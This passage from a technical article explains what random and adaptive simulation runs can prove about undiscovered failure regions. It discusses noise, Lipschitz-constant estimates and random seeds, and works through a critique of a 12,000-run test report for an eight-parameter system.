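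$$(1-pq)^N.$$

With *q* = 10%, the aircraft's 10,000 clean runs rule out regions that fill 0.3% of the cube or more. Testing fewer scenarios and repeating each one, with the same total number of runs, would never lower the chance of missing such a region and would usually raise it. The bound on the overall failure probability is still 0.03%, because that probability already averages over the noise.

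Noise also makes slopes misleading. Two runs of the same scenario can have different margins, and because the distance between them is zero, their slope is infinite. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) corrects for this when the noise has a known maximum, by subtracting twice that maximum from the difference in output. The paper then claims that enough random data will bring the estimate close to the true L with high probability. Its sample size, (1/ε) ln(1/δ), is meant to limit how often a pair's slope exceeds the estimate, but that doesn't limit how steep those pairs can be.

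Keslin instead averages at least four runs of each scenario and assumes normally distributed noise, which gives a lower confidence bound on L. The bound approaches the true value as the number of scenarios grows. Keslin suggests relaxing the confidence level until the bound is more likely to overestimate L. But even at the most relaxed level, the bound can't exceed the steepest slope between the averages, so a pocket that no run has hit doesn't affect it.

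The L in this method also describes the average margin. A scenario with an average margin of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 still fails 2.3% of the time if the noise is normal. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) estimates a Lipschitz constant for the whole distribution of outcomes, which would cover such failures. But its error bound is asymptotic, so it gives no guarantee for any particular number of runs.

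A tester who can set the simulator's random seed can make every run repeatable, which helps developers reproduce a failure. But if every run uses the same seed, any claim of completeness applies only to that seed. Treating the seed as another parameter doesn't allow a Lipschitz proof, because neighboring seeds such as 41 and 42 can produce completely different noise.

### Judging a claim based on 12,000 runs

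Suppose a test report covers another system, with eight parameters and a deterministic simulator. The testers made 2,000 independent uniform draws and then 10,000 runs of an adaptive search. They found several failure regions, but no new failure in the last 5,000 runs. They also estimated L from the data. The report concludes that no failure region remains undiscovered.

The first step is to check the independent runs, which count as evidence only if the testers froze the software before drawing them and kept every result, including runs in which the simulator crashed. If so, the chance that all 2,000 runs miss a given failure region of volume *p* is $(1-p)^{2000}$, which is about 5% at *p* = 0.15%.

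The report's claim covers every failure region, so the 0.15% figure can't be used for all of them if some of the independent runs failed. For 2,000 runs, the formula for finding every region gives *p* = 0.42%. With 95% confidence, the runs hit every failure region that fills at least that much of the scenario space. In eight dimensions, a cube of that volume spans half of every parameter's range. A cube spanning a tenth of each range fills only a hundred-millionth of the space, so the runs almost certainly missed it.

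Any real failures the adaptive runs found are still valid findings. But the runs aren't independent draws, and treating them as independent would reduce the one-region figure from 0.15% to 0.025%, which overstates the evidence sixfold.

The last 5,000 runs don't support the conclusion either. They would look the same whether no failures remained or the search kept returning to regions it had already sampled. Dividing the space into boxes 0.1 wide gives 100 million boxes, and 5,000 runs can visit at most 0.005% of them.

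The estimated L adds nothing either, even if it is correct. Suppose the testers observed a steepest slope of 4 and multiplied it by 1.5 to get L = 6. No arrangement of 12,000 runs in eight dimensions has a dispersion below 1/6, so even a perfect grid would need a margin of at least 1 in every run to cover the space. The failures in this log don't meet that requirement. If the margin is continuous, it also reaches zero at the edge of each known failure region, where the balls shrink to nothing and can't complete the cover.

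The testers could have learned more from the same budget by running the search first, fixing descriptions of the failure regions it found, and then making the 2,000 independent draws. If every failing draw fell inside a described region, the 0.15% figure would apply to all other failures combined, because those failures would form a single set fixed before the draws.

For this version of the software and these eight parameters on their stated scales, the testers can report that the independent sample had at least a 95% chance of hitting every failure region that fills 0.42% or more of the space. To claim that no region remains undiscovered, they would need a reason from outside the log to believe that no failure region is smaller than that. They would also have to investigate every failed independent run, since two runs that look alike may come from different regions.
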